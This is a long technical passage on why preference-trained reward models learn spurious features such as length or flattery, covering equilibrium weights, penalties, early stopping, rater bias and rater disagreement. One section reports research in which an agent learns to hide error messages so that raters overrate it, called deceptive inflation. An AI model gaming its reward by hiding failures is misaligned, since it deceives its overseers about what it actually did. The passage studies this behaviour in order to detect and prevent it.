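Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) think the problem is more general. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, they conclude that preference training makes AI systems "care about every feature of actions that correlates with true value" in training, even with correct labels and unlimited data. They base this on a theorem by Moya and colleagues. Its algebra is correct, but raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model on causal features alone are an exception.

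### The equilibrium weights

Let Δ be the feature difference in a comparison, with the preferred answer first, and let z = β·w·Δ. In DPO, w is the change in the weights from the reference model, and β is the penalty strength that earlier formulas call τ. For an ordinary reward model, β is 1 and w is the whole set of weights. Each comparison adds −log σ(z) to the loss. Moya and colleagues replace σ(z) with the straight line 1/2 + z/4, which is accurate when z is small. The average gradient is then

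−(β/2)·μ + (β²/4)·S·w,

where μ is the average of Δ and S is the difference matrix from the check for collinearity. Setting the gradient to zero gives the equilibrium weights

w = (2/β)·S⁻¹·μ.

The straight line is off by less than 2 percentage points when z is between −1 and 1, but at z = 2 it predicts a choice frequency of 100% instead of 88%.

Take a reward model with one causal and one spurious feature, whose differences have an average square of 1 and a correlation of r. The spurious weight is

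w_s = 2·(μ_s − r·μ_c) / (1 − r²).

Moya and colleagues call the part that comes from μ_s "mean bias", because preferred answers have more of the spurious feature on average, and the part that comes from r·μ_c "correlation leakage". Despite the name, a positive correlation with a valued causal feature lowers the spurious weight in this formula. They prove that if either μ_s or r is non-zero, the spurious weight is "generically" non-zero, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero among all possible combinations of μ and S.

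Another of their theorems gives the split of deployment loss mentioned earlier. Let J(w) be the average log-likelihood of the choices people would make in deployment. The fitted weights ŵ fall short of the best weights w_Q by

[J(w_Q) − J(w_P)] + [J(w_P) − J(ŵ)],

where w_P is the population optimum for the training data. Only the second bracket shrinks as comparisons accumulate. If the average causal differences stay the same, moving from training pairs to deployment pairs changes the log-likelihood by about

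(β/2)·w_s·(change in the average spurious difference).

With β = 1 and a spurious weight of 0.3, a drop in that average from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.15. The theorem does not show that the first bracket is positive. The bracket is zero if the training optimum puts no weight on spurious features and deployment choices follow the same rule.

### How the two channels cancel

Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with true weights w*, which are zero for every spurious feature. Let D be a pair's feature difference with the answers in random order. The rater prefers the first answer with probability σ(w*·D), so the preferred-minus-rejected difference is D with that probability and −D otherwise. For this pair its average is

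(2σ(w*·D) − 1)·D ≈ ½·(w*·D)·D.

Averaging over all pairs gives μ ≈ ½·S·w*, and the equilibrium formula becomes

w = 2·S⁻¹·μ ≈ 2·S⁻¹·½·S·w* = w*.

The spurious weight is therefore zero, even if the spurious feature is strongly correlated with quality. For example, with true weights of (0.4, 0) and a correlation of 0.6, μ is about (0.2, 0.12). Mean bias contributes 2 × 0.12 / 0.64 = 0.375 to the spurious weight, and leakage contributes −2 × 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.64 = −0.375, so the two cancel. Preferred answers do have more of the spurious feature, but its correlation with the causal feature explains all of the difference.

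The exact logistic loss gives the same result without the small-margin approximation. At w*, the predicted probability is correct for every pair, so the average gradient is zero, and because S has full rank, w* is the only minimum. This holds only if the model contains every causal feature and the fit is plain logistic regression, with no penalty, bound or early stopping.

Such raters are an exception to the theorem because their μ depends on S. With five causal and five spurious features, the theorem allows μ to be any ten-dimensional vector. For a given S, raters who follow Bradley-Terry on the causal features can produce only a five-dimensional set of these vectors. That set has measure zero, but it contains the cases a developer hopes for.

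Moya and colleagues reply to a related concern by writing that their theory does not require Bradley-Terry raters, since it depends only on the statistics of feature differences. Those statistics still have implications for how the raters choose. Suppose the preferred-minus-rejected differences follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance C. Among pairs whose difference is D in one order and −D in the other, the odds that the rater preferred the first order are

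density(D) / density(−D) = exp(2·μᵀC⁻¹D).

This is exactly a Bradley-Terry model with weights 2·C⁻¹·μ. If the spurious part of these weights is nonzero, the choices depend on the spurious feature even between answers with equal causal features. Either the raters respond to that feature, which the paper assumes they do not, or the model omits a quality that correlates with it.

### What the linear simulations test

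Moya and colleagues ran gradient descent on three kinds of linear data, with 10,000 comparisons and 30 random seeds for each. For the first kind, they drew the feature differences from a normal distribution with a non-zero mean. By the calculation above, those data amount to choices by Bradley-Terry raters who in general put weight on the spurious features. The fitted spurious weights approached the values given by the equilibrium formula. For the second kind, they simulated raters with an explicit weight on the spurious features.

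The remaining version is the relevant test because its raters used only the causal features. The spurious weights rose above the formula's prediction, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins that had grown beyond 1, where the straight-line approximation is poor, but stopping training too soon would produce the same pattern.

With β = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.005, the linearized gradient gives a total training time of 15,000 × 0.005 × β²/4 = 4.7. If the differences have unit variance and the correlation is 0.75, as in another of their experiments, the direction with the least variance still has exp(−4.7 × 0.25) = 31% of its initial error when training ends. Larger margins slow the correction further. Training longer on the same data would show whether the spurious weight keeps falling.

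The experiment that measured deployment error at different sample sizes also lists labels that depend only on causal features. The experiment limited the norm of the weights to 1, and the theory also defines the population optimum as the best weights within such a bound. If the norm of the true weights exceeds the bound, the fit cannot reach them at any sample size. Moya and colleagues mention that early stopping can impose the bound implicitly.

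The spurious weight in another of the paper's examples has a different cause, exact collinearity, as in the earlier two-weight example. In all three of the example's types of pairs, the spurious feature changes by the same amount as one of the causal features. Gradient descent from zero would divide the causal feature's true weight of 0.1 equally between the two features, and changing the training procedure cannot reveal the correct split.

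### A penalty that does not fade

Developers often penalize large weights to reduce the effect of noise. Linear regression shows how this can create a spurious weight when the features are identified. If the loss is the average squared error plus λ times the sum of squared weights, the population optimum is

w = (S + λI)⁻¹·S·w*,

where I is the identity matrix. With unit variances, a correlation of 0.9, true weights of (1, 0) and λ = 1,

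S + λI = [2, 0.9; 0.9, 2] and S·w* = (1, 0.9),

so w = (1.19, 0.90) / 3.19 = (0.37, 0.28).

The sample size does not appear in this calculation. Without the penalty, the same data would give (1, 0). The penalty favours dividing the weight because (0.5, 0.5) makes nearly the same predictions as (1, 0) on most pairs but has half the sum of squares. Logistic regression with normally distributed differences divides the weight in the same way, though the overall scale and the effective size of λ differ.

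This applies when the penalty stays fixed relative to the average loss. If the developer instead adds a fixed penalty to the total loss over all comparisons, the penalty shrinks relative to that loss in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons, and the spurious weight fades.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a similar result for linear regression with many features, where the labels depend only on the causal part of each input. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the causal part with an unrelated one and calculate the covariance between the new prediction and the original label. The expected covariance is zero without a penalty but can be positive with one. Under further conditions, including enough data for the number of features, the penalty that minimizes ordinary test error lies in a range where a larger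 penalty increases this reliance. A developer who tunes the penalty on an ordinary test set can therefore expect some spurious weight to remain.

A very large penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks the causal weights too. In the two-feature example, the spurious weight peaks at 0.31 when λ is about 0.44 and then falls as λ grows. But its ratio to the causal weight, which determines how the model ranks answers, keeps rising towards 0.9.

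The scale of the features also matters. If the spurious feature takes values three times as large, with the same correlation and penalty, both weights are about 0.21. A one-standard-deviation difference then changes the score by 0.64 for the spurious feature and 0.21 for the causal one, because a small weight on a feature with large values has a large effect. Bombari and Mondelli similarly find that models rely more on spurious features whose variation is concentrated in a few strong directions, such as the background colour of an image. If a language model's representation encodes length more strongly than correctness, a penalty on the final weights will favour length.

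Differences in scale could also help explain why accuracy on the reversed test set levelled off just below 50% in the linear simulation. Suppose the features are normally distributed, have equal scales and are correlated in matching pairs. A norm bound then cannot raise a spurious weight above the correlation times the corresponding causal weight, and accuracy on the reversed set stays above 50%. The bound alone would not explain the simulation's result, but spurious features with a larger scale, or a different link between the spurious features and the labels, could.

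A wide neural network can behave as if it were trained with a penalty even when the developer sets none. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a network with a fixed random hidden layer, trained with squared error. With 2,000 examples and a common activation function, the effective penalty was about 0.05, and the network relied on the spurious part. With a nearly linear activation, the effective penalty was about 0.005, and the reliance almost disappeared. Their formula implies that, with no explicit penalty, the effective penalty halves when the number of examples doubles, provided the network still has far more hidden units than there are examples. More data can therefore remove this part of the fault, but not the part caused by a fixed penalty.

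### Stopping before the weight has gone

Gradient descent from zero raises the spurious weight before lowering it. The weight rises at first because the gradient initially follows μ, and preferred answers have more of both features. The later correction comes mainly from the rare pairs in which the features disagree.

In the regression example with a correlation of 0.9, the spurious weight after training time t is

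w_s(t) = ½·(exp(−0.1·t) − exp(−1.9·t)),

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps and the steps are small. It peaks at 0.40 when t is about 1.6. At a correlation of 0.99, the slower of the two exponents is 0.01 instead of 0.1, so the final decline takes ten times as long.

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) relates stopping at time t to a penalty of λ = 1/t. It proves that, at every stopping time, the expected error from early stopping is at most 1.69 times the error from the matching penalty. The two methods can still give different weights, as the table shows for the example. Each pair gives the causal weight, then the spurious weight.

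| Penalty λ | Weights with the penalty | Matching training time | Weights when training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08, 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.09, 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.37, 0.28 | 1 | 0.47, 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.73, 0.23 | 10 | 0.82, 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.95, 0.04 | 100 | 1.00, 0.00 |

If the developer always stops after the same number of steps, more data will not remove the spurious weight. If training makes one pass over the data with the same batch size and learning rate, a larger dataset also means more steps. The spurious weight may then shrink because training lasts longer, and the developer could mistake this for a fall in sampling error. This may have contributed to the decline in reliance on length in the Stack Exchange experiment, which used each pair only once. Making several passes over a smaller sample would help separate the two effects.

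Training in the hotel experiment by Moya and colleagues could also have stopped too soon. The language model made one pass over 5,000 pairs in batches of eight, or 625 updates, with a spurious correlation of strength 0.99. The labels always favoured the better hotel, so they did not follow Bradley-Terry with finite weights either. More passes over the same pairs would show how much of the fault came from short training.

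Perfectly consistent labels make the correction especially slow. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies classifiers that rely on a spurious feature even though the causal features predict every label. In its simplest example, one causal feature always agrees with the label and one spurious feature usually does. Gradient descent converges to the classifier with the widest margin between the classes. That classifier ignores the spurious feature, but getting close to it takes exponentially long.

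Suppose both features take the values 1 and −1, and the spurious one agrees with the label 95% of the time. The logistic loss keeps falling as the causal weight grows, so there is no finite optimum. The spurious weight approaches ½·log(0.95/0.05) = 1.47, while the causal weight grows only as the logarithm of training time. The ratio of the spurious weight to the causal weight falls towards zero, but halving it requires roughly squaring the training time.

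Longer training does not always remove a spurious weight. Nagarajan and colleagues also trained widest-margin classifiers to separate images of the digits 0 to 4 from images of 5 to 9, with an added feature that imitated a background colour. The classifiers' accuracy with the colours reversed fell as the correlation between colour and class in training rose. With many features, using the colour can make a wide margin on the training examples easier to achieve, even though the images alone are enough to separate them.

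### The wrong choice curve

A spurious weight can also compensate for an incorrect assumption about how consistently raters choose. Suppose raters ignore length. As in the earlier example of a curve that isn't logistic, they prefer the better answer 70% of the time when its quality is one unit higher, and 78% of the time when it is two units higher. In the comparisons, the better answer is always 100 words longer, so the differences in quality and length (in hundreds of words) are (1, 1) and (2, 1), which have full rank.

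Logistic regression with unlimited data matches both frequencies:

w_q + w_L = log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85
2·w_q + w_L = log(0.78/0.22) = 1.27

The solution has weights of 0.42 on quality and 0.43 on length. The model fits every choice frequency exactly, yet it rewards a feature that the raters ignore. The logistic curve rises too steeply to fit both frequencies with quality alone, and the length weight corrects for this by acting as a constant.

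If the better answer were longer in half the pairs at each quality difference and shorter in the other half, the length weight would be zero even with the wrong curve. The choice of pairs therefore affects the weight. When Bradley-Terry is correct, the population optimum can be the same for different sampling schemes. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) calls this invariance fragile because it relies on Bradley-Terry being correct.

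A more flexible curve, such as the one Kallus estimates, can remove the spurious weight without new data if the existing pairs vary enough. The pairs in this example don't, because a logistic curve with a length weight of 0.43 and a different curve with no length weight predict the same two frequencies. If the developer doesn't know the curve, the length weight is not identified. A few pairs in which the better answer is shorter would distinguish the two explanations. When that answer is one unit better, the logistic model predicts that raters choose it about 50% of the time, because the quality weight of 0.42 and the length weight of 0.43 nearly cancel. Raters who ignore length would choose it 70% of the time.

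### Changes to try on the existing comparisons

The developer can retrain on the same comparisons with a weaker penalty, a looser bound and more steps, changing one setting at a time. After each run, the developer should measure how much the score changes with a fixed change in length and with a fixed change in accuracy. The ratio of the two is more informative than the length weight alone, because loosening a penalty usually makes all the weights larger. The developer should use a shifted test set to choose which settings to keep, since a penalty that preserves the spurious weight can perform better on an ordinary test set.

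| Cause | Effect of more comparisons of the same kind | Failure of identification? | Change that needs no new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that always change together | None | Yes | None that the data can justify |
| Penalty fixed relative to the average loss, or a binding norm bound | The spurious weight remains | No | Weaken or remove it; put features on a common scale |
| Fixed number of training steps | The spurious weight remains | No | Train for longer |
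| One short pass through the data | The spurious weight may shrink as the number of steps grows | No | Make more passes |
| Wrong choice curve | The spurious weight remains | Only if the pairs cannot separate the curve from the spurious feature | Fit a more flexible curve, if the pairs vary enough |

Loosening these restrictions increases sampling error, especially when the features are strongly correlated. With hundreds of thousands of comparisons and a short list of features, a developer can usually accept the extra error. But a full reward model may have more adjustable weights than comparisons, so the developer can't remove every restriction, and the choice of optimizer and starting point will still affect the result.

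A test that takes less compute is to refit only the final layer of the trained network, using penalties of several strengths. If the response to length falls relative to the response to accuracy as the penalty weakens, the penalty is at least partly responsible for the spurious weight on length. If the ratio does not change, the cause may be the representation or the choices themselves.

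## Checking what the raters' choices measure

If a weight on length remains after all the checks so far, the raters themselves may favour long answers. In that case, the reward model predicts their choices correctly, and the error comes from treating those choices as a measure of quality.

### A preference or a mistake

Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model but respond to the sum of an answer's true quality q and a bias b:

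P(A preferred to B) = σ((q_A + b_A) − (q_B + b_B)).

Unlimited comparisons identify differences in q + b, but not how much of each difference comes from q and how much from b. In the earlier example, raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and add 0.5 for every 100 words. Longer answers may really be more useful, in which case b is zero, or the extra words may be worthless and raters overrate them by 0.5 per 100. Both explanations give the same choice probability on every possible pair, so no set of comparisons by these raters can show that length should not count. Pairs that separate length from accuracy can remove collinearity, but they can't distinguish these two explanations.

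Human raters' preference for longer answers can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were on average only 2.87 words longer than rejected ones. Flattery may matter more, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference.

Training a policy can enlarge a small bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which the direction of the change depends on how a behaviour covaries with the learned reward in the original model's answers. For a behaviour that appears in a share p of those answers, the formula for the best policy gives

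change in share ≈ p(1 − p)·g / τ,

where g is the average reward of answers with the behaviour minus the average reward of those without it. Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers endorse a user's mistake, and the reward model scores them 0.5 higher. With τ = 0.5, the approximation predicts a rise to 36%. If the gap is the same for every answer, the exact figure is 40%.

Reward models also have biases that their raters don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on answers that isolated particular bias features, and the models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. A developer should therefore show the raters pairs that differ only in the suspected feature. If the raters choose the answer with that feature as often as the reward model predicts, the bias probably comes from the raters.

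### Information from outside the comparisons

A developer can use verified answers to separate quality from bias. Suppose raters choose a correct maths solution over an equally long wrong one 88% of the time, but only 73% of the time when the wrong one is 200 words longer. The extra words reduce the reward difference from 2 to 1. Because they don't make the wrong solution correct, the developer can count the additional wrong choices as mistakes. Fein and colleagues used maths answers for this reason. They wanted a reward model that never prefers a wrong answer merely because it is longer, not one that ignores length everywhere. To apply the estimated bias to essays or medical advice, the developer has to assume that the bias is about the same size there.

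Where nobody can verify the answers, the next option is to compare the raters with better-informed ones. Suppose hurried raters have weights of 2 on accuracy and 0.5 on length, while raters with more time and a search engine have weights of 3 and 0.15. The ratio of length to accuracy falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Greater consistency alone would not change this ratio, so the fall suggests that most of the original length weight was a mistake, if the careful raters are closer to the truth. If the careful raters reward length just as much relative to accuracy, either the length is useful or they share the bias.

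The developer can also assume that some choices are mistakes, such as those that favour an answer because it repeats the user's false belief. The comparisons can't refute such an assumption, and a wrong one harms the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which Bu and colleagues tested two ways of reducing a reward model's reliance on length. Both lowered accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer for its length. Some loss of accuracy is expected when the test labels contain the bias. The failures are more worrying if those prompts needed a long answer.

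Knowing who made each choice does not show who is right. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater k a trust value α_k:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k·(r_A − r_B)).

A negative trust value means that the rater tends to choose the worse answer. Reversing the sign of every trust value and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With enough overlap between the raters' comparisons, the data identify everything except this sign, a constant and the scale. The method fixes the constant and the scale by convention. To choose the sign, it starts with all rewards at zero and all trust values equal, so the majority determines the direction. In simulations with three reliable raters and one who reversed the true ranking, the method found the correct direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, it never did.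 If most raters prefer flattery to accuracy wherever the two conflict, a method like this would assign them higher trust values than the careful minority.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters often judge an AI agent by a short log or a final message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who know that they see only part of what happened. These raters form a belief about what happened and score each observation by the average true reward under that belief. If a given course of events always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns exactly this score, up to a constant. A policy trained on that reward model learns to make the log or message look good to raters.

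In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6, and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts succeed. The log looks the same after a hidden failure as it does when the agent never tried. The table compares each strategy's true average reward with the average that the reward model learns, for different probabilities that raters assign to a hidden failure when they see such a log.

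| Strategy | True average | Learned, if raters suspect 10% | Learned, if raters suspect 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Do not install | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

When raters are trusting, the policy learns to hide errors. Its behaviour changes when their suspicion reaches 83%. Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where the policy raises its apparent reward by making raters overestimate its true reward more. Suspicion can also cause problems. In their other example, a successful installation is silent by default, and an agent with sceptical raters learns to print long logs that the raters would prefer not to read. They call this overjustification, where the policy gives up true reward so that raters underestimate it less.

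For any policy,

apparent reward − true reward = average overestimate − average underestimate.

If training replaces a truly optimal policy with one that looks better but performs worse, the left side rises, so the average overestimate must rise or the average underestimate must fall. The new policy therefore shows at least one of the two faults.

Raters who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often the current policy hid errors would judge its average reward correctly. But training changes the policy, and raters who have never seen an agent hide an error have good reason to assume that no output means the agent did nothing. They then reward the first agent that does hide an error.

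A developer who knows the raters' beliefs can include them in the choice model, but the choices may still not identify the rewards. Suppose raters who see a success message think it equally likely that the agent showed or suppressed errors. Their choices then identify only the average reward of those two outcomes. Rewards of 6 for both outcomes therefore predict the same choices as 2 for success with errors shown and 10 for success with errors suppressed, but the second set favours suppressing errors. Lang and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity consists of all changes to the rewards that average to zero under the raters' beliefs for every observation. This ambiguity vanishes in the example with long logs.

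They also trained policies in four small simulations of these examples. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training with the correct belief model found it in three of the four. In one of those three, the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

Specifying beliefs for real raters is much harder. If no ambiguity about the rewards remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a broader model that covers the raters' true beliefs works as well as specifying those beliefs exactly, and sketches how to build one from a foundation model. A simpler step is to show raters the full record for a sample of pairs, including test results and suppressed errors. If their choices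 change, the developer has found a fault that more comparisons of the short logs would not reveal.

### When raters disagree

Well-informed raters can still want different things. In an example adapted from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, 70% of raters have a reward gap of +1 in favour of answer A over answer B, and 30% have a gap of −3. The share of choices that A wins is

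0.7·σ(1) + 0.3·σ(−3) = 0.512 + 0.014 = 52.6%,

while the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled choices gives A an advantage of 0.10, although B has the higher average reward. A is ahead in about 95% of samples of 1,000 comparisons and in nearly all samples of 10,000. Even if the minority's gap were −30, A would still win 51.2% of choices, because a rater who always chooses B can't express a stronger preference.

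Whether B is the better answer depends on how the developer compares people. Each rater's gap is measured relative to the noise in that rater's own choices, so the minority's larger gap may mean that they care three times as much or only that they choose more consistently. If they are only more consistent, the gaps in a common unit are +1 and −1, and the average is +0.4 in favour of A. The work on average reward assumes all raters' choices are equally noisy.

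Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, accept that assumption and argue for ranking answers by the raters' average reward. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the raters' rewards rank answers the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the raters' preferences. Equal weights are the natural choice, though they regard the choice of weights as a social question as well as a technical one. They then prove that anonymous comparisons do not identify the ranking by average reward when the raters' rewards are unrestricted.

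With unlimited data, DPO instead ranks answers by their Borda count, the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to an alternative drawn from the dataset. A flexible reward model trained on pooled choices does the same. This ranking depends on which alternatives the developer samples. Suppose two equally common types of rater score three answers as follows.

| Rater type | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
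|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, the Borda count favours answer 2. At 4%, it favours answer 1. Shirali and colleagues repeated this kind of test with rewards estimated from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each answer was sampled could alter the ranking for 306 of the questions, and for 136 it changed the top answer.

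Borda counts can also favour a compromise that nobody likes much. Suppose one third of raters score short, medium and long summaries 0, 1 and 4, another third score them 4, 1 and 0, and the rest score them 0, 1 and 0. The short and long summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but raters choose the medium one over each of the others 50.3% of the time.

Aouad and colleagues explain the bias another way. If rewards are linear and the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the pooled fit points in the same direction as an average of the raters' weights that counts less certain raters more. With one feature of variance 1, a rater whose weight is 1 counts about 1.8 times as much as a rater whose weight is −3. In the 70/30 population, this is enough to make the pooled weight positive.

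Their sign estimator replaces the logistic loss with a count of how often the answer the model scores higher matches the rater's choice. If the raters' tastes are distributed symmetrically around their mean, the majority chooses the answer with the higher average reward in each pair, and the estimator recovers the right ranking. It does not recover the size of the differences in reward, and its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The 70/30 population is not symmetric, and because A wins the majority of choices there, the sign estimator would also rank A first.

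Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other. With 200,000 training comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the fitted and true average weights from about 63° to 41°. The share of pairs ranked in the opposite order to the average reward fell from 12–13% to about 8%. The simulated tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry, but its error was still large.

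### Telling disagreement from noise

A choice frequency of 50% can come from raters who all choose at random, from two camps with opposite views, or from raters who see a tie but have to pick an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish these cases. They propose asking some raters the same question twice. For any pair of answers,

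disagreement between two raters − disagreement between one rater's two choices = τ_q / 2,

where τ_q measures lasting differences between raters (it is unrelated to the penalty τ). In the 70/30 example, two different raters disagree 49.9% of the time, but a single rater contradicts an earlier choice only 30.2% of the time. If everyone shared the pooled gap of 0.10, both figures would be 49.9%.

The formula assumes that a rater's two choices on the same pair are independent given that rater's tastes. Raters who remember their first answer will seem too consistent, so the developer should leave some time between the two choices. Letting raters abstain identifies how often they see no clear winner. The developer needs to collect repeated choices and abstentions for only a subset of pairs. These data show where raters disagree, but they don't determine the average reward, because two choices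 per rater reveal how much the choice probabilities vary but not the full distribution of reward gaps.

### Recovering the average reward

Pooled comparisons can be enough if rewards are linear in known features. For two very similar answers, the earlier straight-line approximation to σ gives a pooled choice frequency of about

1/2 + (average weights · Δ) / 4.

Aouad and colleagues give the corresponding condition, that feature differences cover a region around zero. In the 70/30 example, suppose another pair differs in the same way but only 35% as much. The gaps are then 0.35 and −1.05, and A wins 48.8% of choices, which is the correct direction. But putting this figure two standard errors below 50% would take about 7,400 comparisons. Ordinary logistic regression also fits the larger differences, so its weights remain wrong.

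Several choices by each known rater give more information. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies the rank condition to each rater separately, so enough varied comparisons by one rater identify that rater's weights. The developer can then average the weights across raters. But each rater must make at least as many varied comparisons as there are weights, which is impractical with thousands of weights unless raters share parameters or fall into a few types.

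A less demanding method uses pairs of choices by the same rater to estimate how much rewards vary, then corrects DPO for that variation. In a simulation by Shirali and colleagues, the correction moved the policy closer to the optimum. In the 70/30 example, though, it would move the fitted gap from 0.10 to about 0.17, further from the true −0.2, because it accounts for the spread of the gaps but not for a minority with much stronger views.

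If every type of rater labels the same pair, unanimous votes reveal the average. For independent Bradley-Terry choices with gaps d₁, d₂ and so on,

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(d₁ + d₂ + …).

With ten raters split 70/30, the gaps sum to 7 − 9 = −2, so B wins 88% of their unanimous votes. But they are unanimous on only about one such pair in 10,000. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a broad class of losses that train the policy directly can converge to the right answer only by discarding the pairs on which raters disagree. They suggest training a reward model for each type instead, then averaging the scores.

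They also tested unanimous labels on Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types of rater who preferred short, medium or long texts. For each pair, they drew new votes until all three types agreed. The reward model's agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%.

### Choices among three answers

Asking raters for the best of three answers can reveal types of rater that two-way choices hide. Suppose half the raters put a weight of 2 on length and half put a weight of −2. Their opposite tastes cancel in every two-way choice, but not when they choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, each one unit longer than the last.

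| Raters | Any two-way choice | Long, medium, short |
|---|---|---|
| Half favour length, half oppose it | 50% each | 44%, 12%, 44% |
| Nobody cares about length | 50% each | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 economics paper by Fox and colleagues. With unlimited raters, one choice per rater among at least three answers identifies the whole distribution of weights, provided that certain conditions hold. Each rater must follow the logit model with linear rewards, and the distribution must not have extremely heavy tails. The features must vary over a region around zero, and the answers shown must be independent of the raters' tastes. That last condition, like unconfoundedness, is doubtful when people write their own prompts.

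In a test with simulated personalities, two of the three types had exactly opposite tastes, and each rater made only one choice. Changing from two-way to three-way choices raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposed types and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third type. Models trained with known types reached 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0%, so much of the practical problem remained unsolved despite identification in theory.

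### Ratings of single answers

The threshold labels of Fang and colleagues can also capture disagreement between raters, as a larger spread in an answer's perceived quality. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this disagreement only by shrinking the difference between the two answers' mean perceived quality.

But the formula that recovers the mean and the spread assumes that ratings are normally distributed. Suppose B is worth 0 to everyone, A is worth 1 to 70% of raters and −3 to the rest, and each rating has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. With thresholds of −1 and 1, A passes 69% and 35% of the time. The two-threshold formula gives A a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 2.3, instead of the true −0.2 and 2.1. The fitted model would still rank A above B. Averaging full numerical ratings would get the order right if all raters used the scale in the same way.

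### Features that every rater rewards

Differences between raters can also help identify spurious features. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) consider raters whose rewards are linear in different subsets of hidden features. For example, if one rater responds to accuracy, completeness and length, and another to accuracy, completeness and headings, they share only accuracy and completeness. They prove that the shared features can be identified as a group, but not individually, when the features and the raters' weights vary enough. The proof assumes that noisy rewards are observed for each rater, so with comparison data those rewards would have to be identified first.

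The features common to all raters are the true ones only if every rater uses all the true features and no spurious feature influences every rater. A method that keeps only the common features would discard accuracy if one careless rater ignored it, and would keep length if every rater favoured long answers. The researchers' experiments cover a different case, where the developer already has a measure of the spurious feature.

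The second condition is least plausible for biases that many raters share, such as a preference for answers that agree with them. A developer can try to meet it by recruiting raters whose irrelevant tastes differ, including some whose judgments of verified answers have shown that length or flattery doesn't sway them.

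## Collecting pairs that differ in one feature

Several of the faults described so far arise because answers differ in many ways at once, so that the more accurate answer also tends to be longer. A developer can remove such correlations by changing the answers, either by editing a single feature and leaving the rest alone or by deciding at random which answers get the feature.

### What an edited pair adds

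In the earlier two-weight example, every feature difference is (1, 1), so the comparisons identify only the sum of the weights on accuracy and length. Suppose the developer now pads some answers with 100 words of filler and asks raters to compare each padded answer with its original. The difference is then (0, 1). If such pairs make up a share q of the data, the difference matrix is

S = (1 − q)·[1, 1; 1, 1] + q·[0, 0; 0, 1] = [1 − q, 1 − q; 1 − q, 1].

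Its determinant is q(1 − q), which is positive for any mixture, so the rank condition holds. If raters choose the padded answer half the time, the weight on length is 0. The two weights add up to 2, so the weight on accuracy is 2. With 1,000 original comparisons and 400 padded pairs, the standard errors are about 0.10 for length and 0.14 for accuracy.

An edited pair constrains only the weights on the features that were edited. Suppose correct answers also always have a more confident tone, an unlisted feature, so every original difference in accuracy, length and tone is (1, 1, 1). Padded pairs set the weight on length to zero, but accuracy and tone can still split the total weight of 2 in any proportion. Editing accuracy alone instead gives a difference of (1, 0, 0), which fixes the weight on accuracy at 2 however many unlisted features accompany it. The weights on length and tone then only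 have to sum to zero. They could be 1 and −1, but gradient descent from zero leaves both at zero. This is a good reason to edit causal features as well as spurious ones, since a developer can usually list the features that make an answer good more completely than the features that merely correlate with them.

### Random assignment and omitted qualities

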